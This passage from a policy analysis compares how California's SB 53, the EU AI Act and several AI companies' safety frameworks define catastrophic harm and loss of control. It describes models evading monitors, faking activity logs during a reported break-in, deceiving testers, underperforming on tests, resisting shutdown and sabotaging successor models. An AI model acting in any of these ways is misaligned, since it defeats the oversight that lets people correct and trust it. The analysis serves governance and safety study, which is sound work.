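- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

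Under the Act, a single death qualifies, and so does a breach of rights in which nobody is injured. The Act also uses the word "irreversible", which is rare in laws about AI, but applies it only to infrastructure. If people permanently lost their ability to change their government, this clause would cover the loss only if a lawyer could argue that the government is infrastructure. There is some basis for that argument, because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive that includes central public administration among its sectors.

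The voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a legal definition of losing control of a model. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control by whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a model, so an incident can qualify even if nobody dies.

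However, the EU's Code lets each company decide how much of the risk is acceptable and what levels of capability require it to act. The Code therefore describes what belongs in the category without setting a minimum severity. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses California's casualty figures as an example in its account of the risk, though the Code sets no such figures.

Case A fits the European definitions of harm well, but Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model OpenAI blamed. Signatories of the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, and the Code counts cyberattacks as such breaches. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Whether this exclusion applies is open to argument,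 because the Act also requires providers to assess risks that stem from development. OpenAI would find it harder to make the same objection about GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in Europe.

### The seizure of power and the slow hand-over

California's definition misses case B because there are no mass casualties and the models took none of the three routes. They gave no help with weapons of mass destruction, they acted under close human supervision, and they did not evade their user, since the user was the defence minister. If the plotters got around the developer's safeguards, that was evasion by people, not by the models. Raising or lowering the threshold of 50 casualties would not bring the case under the definition. To cover the coup, a lawmaker would have to add both a new route and a new kind of harm.

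SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A coup is not lawful, but leaders can take power through steps that each look legal at the time, and officials who did so would surely claim the exclusion.

In Europe, the coup clearly counts as a systemic risk because it destroys a democratic process and harms society as a whole. It would probably also be a serious incident, because plotters who used AI to find and silence their opponents would almost certainly break EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Code's loss-of-control category would not apply, since the models remained under someone's control. Its manipulation category might apply if the plotters used a model to deceive voters or officials on a large scale.

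Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes that each event leads to no further harm. The company rows use only the companies' published definitions of severe harm. A model may cross one of a company's capability thresholds even if the event doesn't meet that company's definition.

| Law or framework | A: models break into another company | B: bloodless seizure of power | C: gradual hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
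| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Only if it points to a later incident of the required size | No | No |
| SB 53, reportable incident | No, according to the state; arguable as deception | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Yes | Arguably |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably, if the Act covers the model | Probably, through fundamental rights | Doubtful |
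| EU Code, loss of control | Yes, if the Act covers the model | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Only with vast economic damage | Only with vast economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Right category, but probably too little harm | Perhaps, as manipulation | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No | Perhaps, in a powerful country | Perhaps, if many countries do it |
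| Google DeepMind | Probably not | Perhaps | Unclear |
| Meta | No | Only with significant financial loss | Only with significant financial loss |
| xAI | Not by its figures, which cover misuse only | No | No |
| Microsoft | Probably not | Probably, as a threat to national security | Perhaps |
| Amazon | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |

Case C is the furthest from qualifying. It meets none of the American laws' criteria, including the single-incident rule, because it contains no incident. It consists of twenty years of sensible purchasing decisions, so there is no date from which a company could count its 15 days or 72 hours. The European test for a serious incident has a similar problem. A lawyer could try the clause on irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but it would be odd to call the change a disruption when the country's ministries run more smoothly than they ever did.

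The EU's definition of systemic risk is more likely to cover this case, because it doesn't require a single event and "society as a whole" describes the victim fairly well. But each provider must assess the risk of its own model, and in this country a dozen providers each supply a small share of the systems. One provider's system drafts budgets, another's assesses benefit claims, and a third's advises judges. Each provider could examine its own model carefully and truthfully report that withdrawing it would make very little difference.

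## When a framework lists loss of control, what does it measure?

A provider that has to assess loss of control usually tests its own model, because it can run experiments on the model but can't test the effects on a whole country. Testers check how long the model can work alone, whether it lies, and whether it could get past the people and software that monitor it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Anthropic have all written thresholds of this kind, and a model can cross several of them without anyone dying or losing money.

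### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into tiers by their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their potential to take unauthorized action. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow scenarios where testers have prompted it heavily. A Tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection under several kinds of evaluation. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

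Each of the upper tiers combines skill at work with skill at concealment, so a model that was mediocre at programming but could hide everything it did would not fit neatly into either. A model could also reach Tier 3 while running on one isolated computer that an engineer could unplug at any time.

Whether a model meets the Tier 3 definition depends on the monitors as well as the model. OpenAI could in principle take a model out of Tier 3 by building better monitoring, without changing the model. That makes sense, since control is a relation between people and a machine, but it also makes the threshold hard to fix in advance.

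OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. So the firmest part of its loss-of-control category covers models that speed up AI research, while the parts on deception and evasion, which are closer to what most people would mean by losing control, are provisional.

### Google DeepMind's tracked level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two grades of threshold. A model at a "critical capability level" could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

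One tracked level concerns stealth (a model's ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment). A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

This comes close to a threshold for non-lethal loss of control, since it mentions neither casualties nor money, but the company has put it in the lower, tracked level. The company periodically assesses models at this level for misalignment risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, and adds safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. At a critical level, it would also need a safety case. The tracked level does not bar the company from developing the model further.

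*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but calls this definition "notably vague", because it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached the level. The commentator considers it arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The wording "cannot rule out" at least sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, since one that knows little about its model ought to reach the level sooner, but the company itself decides what it can rule out.

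### Honesty scores at xAI and Meta

xAI has a much simpler rule. Under its August 2025 framework, a model may be deployed only if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK is below one in two. MASK's designers first establish what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then put it under pressure to say something else. If it contradicts its own belief, they count a lie. A sincere mistake does not count.

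Honesty matters for control because people who cannot trust a model's account of its own actions will struggle to correct it. But xAI's limit is generous, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. A model's honesty also doesn't establish whether people can control it. A model could truthfully report that it had copied itself to a thousand servers and would not stop, and one that lied often might still be easy to switch off.

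Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives two similar thresholds as illustrations. A model should score at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. Both thresholds apply only once a model reaches certain capability levels. If Meta's 40% is the share of honest answers, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still pass, whereas a model that lied that often would fail xAI's test. The comparison is rough because a model can also dodge a question rather than lie or answer honestly.

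### Meta counts the failure of control itself

Meta's phrase about large-scale casualties or significant financial loss applies to its cyberattack outcomes, not to loss of control, which Meta added to its framework in April 2026. For loss of control, the catastrophic outcome is the failure of a control mechanism. Meta lists two such failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Neither requires a death or a financial loss. If a Meta model had broken into Hugging Face and faked its activity logs, the framework might well have covered the danger, despite the limited damage.

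Meta reasons that many routes to loss of control pass through the same few mechanisms, whereas the harms that result may be impossible to foresee. Similarly, a fire inspector can recognize that locked exits are dangerous without predicting how a fire will start.

Meta still considers the eventual harm. In a footnote, it assumes that a system outside human control would sooner or later cause a catastrophe, because it would not always perform as intended. Meta makes this assumption once, for every model, so an analyst who believed that escaped copies would stay harmless would still have to treat the loss of monitoring as a catastrophic outcome, even though most of the other companies' definitions of severe harm would let the analyst exclude the case.

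Meta tests for these failures in two stages. It starts with fairly simple checks, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can behave differently when testers are evaluating it. If a model passes any of these checks, Meta runs harder and more realistic tests, which also cover its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. If Meta finds that deploying the model could contribute substantially to a failure of control, it must reduce the risk first.

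The same revision that added to the kinds of catastrophe Meta counts also weakened its commitment for the highest level of risk. The prescribed response changed from "Stop" in the 2025 framework to "Develop with Mitigations" in the new one.

### Anthropic measures harm as a change in the odds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

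Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 4%, and a model that helps to train its successor plants a flaw that raises the chance to 7% (both numbers are invented). Nobody can find the flaw or undo its effects. On the day of the sabotage nobody is hurt, and there is a 93% chance that the catastrophe never comes. Anthropic's wording still covers the sabotage, because the harm is the increase itself:

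Δp = p₁ − p₀ = 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03

Here p₀ is the probability of a later catastrophe without the sabotage, and p₁ is the probability with it. In the formula for expected harm, h would then be a rise in the probability of a disaster, whereas other analysts would use a number of deaths. The threshold also includes irreversibility, which a casualty count omits.

According to Anthropic, the threshold will at first apply mostly to AI systems used inside major AI companies. These systems could interfere with the training and deployment of later models, or with the evidence about whether those models are safe. It may later apply to systems in government.

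Nobody can observe the odds, which is the obvious weakness of this measure. Two experts could disagree tenfold about p₀, and nothing that happened this year would show which was right. Anthropic does not say how large a "substantial" increase is, or calculate it. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, based on tests of what the models can do, evidence about what they tend to do, and restrictions on their use. Anthropic itself promises to publish reports describing its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry but does not guarantee that it will.

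The harm in Anthropic's threshold also depends entirely on the later catastrophe. If a system quietly made itself impossible to switch off and then used its position to prevent wars and pandemics, people would have permanently lost control of it, but a later catastrophe would be less likely. The threshold would count this as harm only if the permanent loss of control was itself the catastrophe.

The threshold takes account of how heavily people rely on a system, so it might apply to the imaginary country that handed its decisions to AI. By the tenth year, say, the country's ministries and courts depend on models with access to nearly everything. If those models were also capable of subterfuge, then under Anthropic's recommendation their developer would have to argue that they will not commit sabotage. The developer could truthfully argue this, because the models obey their operators, and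 the country would keep handing its decisions to AI.

### Why the automation of AI research is on the list

Several companies connect loss of control with AI that automates AI research. Meta and OpenAI fear that new abilities might appear faster than the companies can evaluate them. Google DeepMind worries that such models could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", and Anthropic mentions rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. Their thresholds refer to the work a model could do or the pace of AI progress.

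| Company | Work that a model could do | Pace of AI progress that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | All the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Substantially faster than historical rates, through the use of the model |
| Anthropic | All the work of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Double the expected rate, and double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause |
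| Meta | Research tasks typical of a senior engineer who improves AI at Meta | Models master new benchmarks within six months of release, repeatedly and in several fields |

Doubling the rate of progress is a strict condition because it requires two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

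A company can observe how fast its own research moves, so research speed is a convenient proxy for a more diffuse danger. None of the three assesses society's ability to manage AI risks, even though Google DeepMind gives the loss of that ability as its reason for concern.

Once its threshold is reached, Anthropic also recommends that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, and no insider, even a company's chief executive, should get significant help in causing catastrophic harm. This recommendation would cover a defence minister who used AI to take over a democracy if the coup counted as a catastrophe.

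### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation can also do great harm without killing anyone. Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies the company ran to try to measure this, with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Researchers recorded each person's attitude to a topic and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had no AI, another talked to a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate, and the third talked to a model that had such an instruction. Afterwards, they measured attitudes again and looked at what people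 chose to do. Participants made simulated investments in the financial studies and gave their preferences among dietary supplements in the health studies.

The models used manipulative tactics most when researchers told them to. They were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. As King acknowledges, behaviour in a controlled experiment may not predict behaviour outside it.

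These studies come closer to measuring a loss of human agency than the frameworks' loss-of-control tests do, because they recorded whether people's choices had changed, while the tests examine models. But a changed preference between supplements is far from a stolen election. And because results did not carry over between fields, the company cannot use its investment studies to estimate how a model would affect voters. It would have to study each high-stakes setting separately, then decide how many changed minds amount to "severe" harm.

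OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. Under its governance framework, it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is still working out how to assess manipulation and prefers to rely on monitoring after release.

A company that watches how people use its model may spot an influence campaign that no test would have predicted, because a campaign needs accounts, an audience and coordination, none of which exists in a laboratory. But monitoring begins once the model is in use, so it cannot give the company a reason to delay the release. It also works poorly for models that people can download and run themselves.

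### From a test score to the world

Anyone who draws a conclusion about human control from a loss-of-control test has to infer that the model would behave the same way outside the test, that it could then escape its developer's control, and that people would lose something important as a result. Two papers from 2026 examine the earlier inferences.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a model might need to escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use.

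The reviewers rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned against that property. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The reviewers add that it may be impossible to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly.

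Situational awareness was the only property whose verdict changed direction depending on how strict the raters were. It was "highly implausible" under strict scoring and "weakly plausible" under lenient scoring. Google DeepMind's tracked level relies on this property, so whether a model reaches that level could depend heavily on the choice of test.

The review covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025, and some of its caution is now out of date. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which shows that the danger is not confined to artificial tests, although a single breach is little evidence of how often models would do such things.

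Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict failures from many small tests. They gave 13 models 29 tasks and combined the results into a single score:

score = M × C × E

M stands for misaligned motive, C for the capability to do harm and E for the ability to evade monitoring, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The researchers then tested the models on 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when a model achieved a harmful aim without the monitor detecting it.

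Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The 0.84 figure is uncertain because it rests on only 13 models, five of them from the same Qwen family. With that many models, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Some correlation was also to be expected, because the researchers built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, the same components that go into the score.

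Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two had similar capabilities. A company whose thresholds refer only to capabilities would treat the two models alike. Developers can also use tests of what models tend to do to find out what to fix. The researchers cut one model's average failure rate from 32% to 22% by retraining it on its particular weaknesses and telling the monitor what to look for.

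Neither paper can show how much control a society has left. Uuk and colleagues leave out cases in which people voluntarily hand over decisions. Huang and colleagues multiply their three factors, so a model with no misaligned motive scores zero regardless of the other two. In the imaginary country, the systems do what their operators ask, so they would score close to zero in both the first year and the twentieth. By the twentieth year, the officials who could have done the work themselves would have retired, and tests of the models would not detect this.

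Meta at least lists a "loss of human oversight capacity" among the outcomes it thinks need more research. In this outcome, people can no longer understand, review or override AI decisions, perhaps because their skills have faded after long reliance on AI. Meta recognizes that this could happen gradually as reliance grows throughout society. It expects to need new kinds of evaluation and monitoring to study the problem, including analysis of how models are used inside the company.

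Meta has not set a threshold for this outcome, and its general criteria would make one awkward to write. To qualify, a catastrophe must have immediate effects or be impossible to remedy. Meta leaves harms that are gradual or partly reversible to its other safety processes. In the early years of the hand-over, the imaginary country's government could still hire and train new officials, so the case would fall outside the framework unless Meta considered where the hand-over was leading. Otherwise, it would qualify only once the hand-over could no longer be reversed.

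## Why did the frameworks settle on deaths and dollars?

Meta and OpenAI publicly explain how they decide which risks enter their frameworks, so part of the answer is on record. Meta uses four criteria, including its rule that a catastrophe must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI has a similar list of five. The rest of the answer has to be inferred from the older industries whose methods AI companies borrowed, from the bargaining over California's law, and from motives that outsiders suspect but cannot prove.

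### What the companies say

OpenAI published its criteria in April 2025 and said in a footnote that Meta's first framework had helped inform them. The last column of the table applies both lists to permanent disempowerment without deaths, as in the imaginary country once nobody can reverse its hand-over to AI.

| Criterion | What the companies require | Does permanent, bloodless disempowerment meet it? |
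|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to the harm. Meta also requires a scenario that it can simulate | Perhaps for OpenAI, doubtful for Meta |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Not with current tests |
| Severe (OpenAI) or catastrophic (Meta) | OpenAI: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta: large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Not for OpenAI, unless the economic damage is vast. Yes for Meta |
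| Net new | People could not bring about the outcome at that scale or cost without advanced AI | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Yes |

Permanent disempowerment meets the last criterion on OpenAI's list because nobody can undo it, although that criterion seems to exclude slow harms. It fails OpenAI's list mainly because it doesn't meet the severity criterion, and it probably fails Meta's because nobody knows how to simulate twenty years of government.

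OpenAI's "measurable" criterion applies to a model's capabilities, not to the harm they could cause, so it doesn't explain the preference for deaths, even though deaths are easy to count. Deaths from a nuclear weapon can be counted too, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks off its main list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta is also holding back a category for AI that controls physical machines, such as swarms of drones, although the sample outcome it gives is large-scale death, injury or property damage. OpenAI does track AI that improves itself, even though it calls the consequences "hard-to-predict".

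Both companies keep lists of risks that don't yet meet their criteria. OpenAI's includes three that bear on loss of control: models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their own safeguards, and models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI says the first is on the list because its account of how the harm would come about is not yet mature enough. Meta's list includes the gradual loss of human oversight, and Meta wants more research before such outcomes "can be rigorously measured". Both companies therefore present these omissions as temporary, and Meta reviews its framework at least once a year.

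The companies also say their other safety processes cover what the frameworks leave out, including lesser harms at OpenAI and gradual ones at Meta. These processes may work well. But the frameworks bar a company from releasing a model that crosses a threshold until it has reduced the risk, while for matters outside its framework, Meta says only that final decisions "may also consider additional factors".

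### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's beta framework of 2023 had a category for persuasion, and the company tested models before release for their ability to manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company ended this practice in April 2025. OpenAI said it would rely on its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

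OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. One was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on technical standards and state bills for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The other was that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion, because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm.

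This second reason is close to circular. If severe harm means deaths, injuries and economic damage, a propaganda campaign that decides an election usually won't count as severe, but only because OpenAI defined severe harm that way. OpenAI's wish to focus on the gravest risks explains why it set a high threshold, but not why it measures harm in casualties and money.

Several people whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed objected. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and other policy institutes, said the change ignored context, because persuasion might be an existential danger to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

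An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, found the decision to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service reasonable, since testers struggle to evaluate it before release and the risk is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with weapons or hacking. Goldman and Kahn mention an experiment that illustrates the ambivalence, in which researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Presumably, a model with that ability could also persuade people of false beliefs.

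Knowledge of viruses can also be used for good or harm, and OpenAI still tracks it. But almost everyone agrees that a biological attack is bad, while people who agree that a model changed a million votes may disagree about whether it misled or informed the voters. This is the strongest point in the defence, though it concerns how to judge the outcome more than how to measure it.

### Limits borrowed from reactors and aircraft

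Safety engineers set limits in terms of deaths long before frontier models existed. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. When a risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

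Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries. The shipping industry is an exception because it carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Even so, it took its ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, where analysts had estimated the benefits from company revenues.

A common unit lets people compare different kinds of danger. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the flying debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the old ones. Koessler and colleagues see the same advantage for AI, because a company that expresses biological and cyber risks in expected deaths or dollars can hold both to the same standard and divide its safety budget sensibly. This doesn't work for a harm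 such as a stolen election, because nobody knows how to convert it into deaths or dollars.

They also suggest that companies and regulators might start with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as fatalities. In the same footnote, they warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption, which still need suitable metrics. The industry has largely followed the suggestion to start with easily measured harms, but not the warning about the others.

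Koessler and colleagues also point to an ethical assumption. Risk thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, so they favour outcomes over processes and general welfare over individual liberties. A strict follower of that principle may see little wrong with the imaginary country, whose people eat well and live long. The objection is about process, since its people can no longer choose differently. A regulator can build other principles into a threshold. For example, some American rules are stricter near schools and hospitals. But protecting people's ability to choose would require a deliberate addition to the method.

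The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explicitly borrows from nuclear energy, finance and national security. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. It also quotes the US emergency agency FEMA, whose definition of a catastrophic incident includes severe effects on "national morale, and/or government functions". But when the Forum describes what AI frameworks prioritize, it mentions severe harm to many people and economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and leaves out government functions.

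The Forum says it kept the list narrow because countries generally acknowledge these extreme risks, while culture may shape how people see other risks from AI. It argues that this agreement makes the listed risks well suited to methods from safety engineering. A company that sells the same model in many countries also has an interest in a definition of harm that all their governments accept, and few definitions would get wider agreement than one based on mass death.

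### A worked example

A fatality-based risk threshold for AI might work as follows. Suppose a company decides that its model may raise the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people by no more than one in a million. This limit is at the lenient end of those that Koessler and colleagues found other industries accept for accidents of that size. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million (these estimates are invented).

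added risk = 20 × (0.000003 − 0.000001) = 0.00004 per year

The model adds a risk of one in 25,000 per year, which is 40 times the limit. That is only 0.04 expected deaths a year, but the company could not release the model without safeguards that removed at least 97.5% of the added risk.

Another regulator might have reached a different conclusion. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of killing 1,000 people as unacceptable and a one-in-a-million risk as acceptable. The model's risk falls between these limits, so the company would have to reduce it as far as was reasonable. Switzerland's limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion, and the model's risk is 40,000 times that.

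A bloodless coup could not breach any of these limits. Regulators often plot them on a chart where the number of deaths starts at one, so an event that kills nobody cannot be shown.

### How California arrived at 50 people and a billion dollars

A legislature has the further difficulty of holding a company responsible for harm that someone else, or a machine, may have done. It has to decide when the company's model caused the harm, what the company should have foreseen, and what a court could establish afterwards. California worked on these problems in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53.

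The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1047* (2024) describes the earlier bill as it stood that June. The committee analysed the later bill twice, in July and September, both times under the title *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", without a number | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
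| Money | At least 500 million dollars | More than 1 billion dollars | More than 1 billion dollars, not counting lost share value |
| One event or several? | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Harms not on the list | Other grave harms to public safety and security, if comparably severe | None | None |
| Incidents reportable without injury or damage | Escapes, thefts and failures of control that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | Deception only, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

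An early draft of SB 1047 covered a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The committee noticed that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could have stabbed them just as easily without the robot. It replaced the rule with a narrower exclusion for harm caused by information that is already public, and a version of this exclusion survives in SB 53.

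The California Chamber of Commerce objected that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, not with a developer who could not foresee or block every possible use. SB 53 partly accommodates this concern by covering only "foreseeable and material" risks and harm to which a model would materially contribute.

A company can more easily accept such tests for a chemical attack than for damage to a democracy. An attack leaves victims, a weapon and perhaps a record of what the attacker asked the model. An election has millions of voters, each with several reasons for their vote, and a court would struggle to determine what one model had changed. Attribution is even harder when many models each make a small difference. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for cases where no single model adds enough risk to cross a threshold, but the increases add up. This could happen with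 the dozen providers in the imaginary country.

Both analyses of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warn that persuasive AI could undermine democratic institutions and that those who control powerful systems might use them to suppress dissent. But they also describe widespread social harms and loss of human control as less established risks, still under scientific debate. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had advised legislators to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, and the committee names this advice as the basis for SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Evidence and attribution are therefore stated reasons for the law's narrow scope.

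Legislators probably also wanted something a court could count, though this is an inference. The vetoed bill's clause on other grave harms might have let a lawyer argue that a bloodless coup was as severe as a mass-casualty attack, but SB 53 has no such clause.

Politics explains some of the rest. According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 in several ways to address opposition, including by requiring some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. The narrowing mattered within a year, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had faked parts of their activity logs. Under the July wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report them for deceiving their developer, without anyone first deciding whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

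The dollar figure had doubled between the two bills. The casualty figure instead fell, from 100 to 50, which made the bill broader. These changes look more like the result of negotiation than of any calculation about AI. But legislators could at least negotiate over these numbers, because two sides can settle between 50 and 100 deaths far more easily than they can agree on how much loss of self-government is too much.

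### Motives that observers suspect

Some critics think the companies simply want to sell their products. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the removal of persuasion made him wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said competitive pressure really governs its decisions. He was responding to another change in the same revision, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

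Commercial interest would give a company reason to prefer few, high thresholds. Persuasion is awkward to restrict, because a model that teaches or sells well is also good at changing minds. But commercial interest explains less well why the frameworks count deaths and dollars. A company that wanted freedom to release its models could set a threshold for lost agency so high that no model would reach it. OpenAI has not avoided every burdensome threshold, either. It kept the one for cyberattacks, which its Astra model later reached. The critics offer their explanation as a suspicion and cite no evidence from inside the company.

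It seems more likely that companies do not want to judge political outcomes. A threshold for political harm would require OpenAI to decide which elections were fair and how much influence over voters was legitimate. Many people who distrust AI companies would distrust them most in that role. There are hints of this reluctance in the documents. OpenAI wants society-wide solutions to persuasion, the Forum says that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit need public debate, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.

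Even so, companies already make political judgements. OpenAI restricts the use of its products in campaigns and investigates influence operations, which requires it to tell propaganda from ordinary argument. Setting a limit based on deaths also requires value judgements about how much risk to life is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. The advantage of counting deaths is that people of every political party want fewer of them.

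### Can anyone measure the deaths?

Companies cannot estimate deaths and dollar losses from AI reasonably well, which counts against the idea that they chose these measures because they are measurable. Koessler and colleagues call current risk estimates "highly unreliable". Analysts have few past incidents to learn from, so they rely on models and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do, but they know less than governments about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

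In the worked example, the result depends on whether an attacker's chance of success rises from one in a million to three in a million. No one has observed enough attacks to tell these figures apart. If the true figure with the model were 1.04 in a million, the added risk would be 0.8 in a million and the company could release the model with no further safeguards.

The best reply is that an event can be hard to predict but easy to recognize. Nobody can say how likely an AI-assisted attack on 1,000 people is, but if one happened, everyone would know, and officials could count the dead. Two experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold are still estimating the likelihood of the same event, and smaller attacks and near misses will gradually show which of them is closer. Experts on human agency, however, may disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is, what would count as one, and whether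 it has already begun.

This is a good reason to start with deaths but a weaker reason to count only deaths, because people can recognize some non-lethal losses too. Meta already treats losing the ability to monitor a model as a catastrophic outcome, and a company could confirm that loss without counting victims.

OpenAI brought persuasion back as a category in its governance framework, partly to satisfy European law, before it had worked out how to assess the risk. This also suggests that the difficulty of measuring persuasion was never the only obstacle to including it.

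## Do definitions of existential risk include outcomes in which nobody dies?

Anthropic's policy refers to "existential threats" without giving a number of deaths, so its scope depends partly on what "existential" means. Since 2002, philosophers' main definitions of the term have included both extinction and futures in which billions of people are alive but humanity's prospects are permanently ruined.

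### Four ways to lose the future

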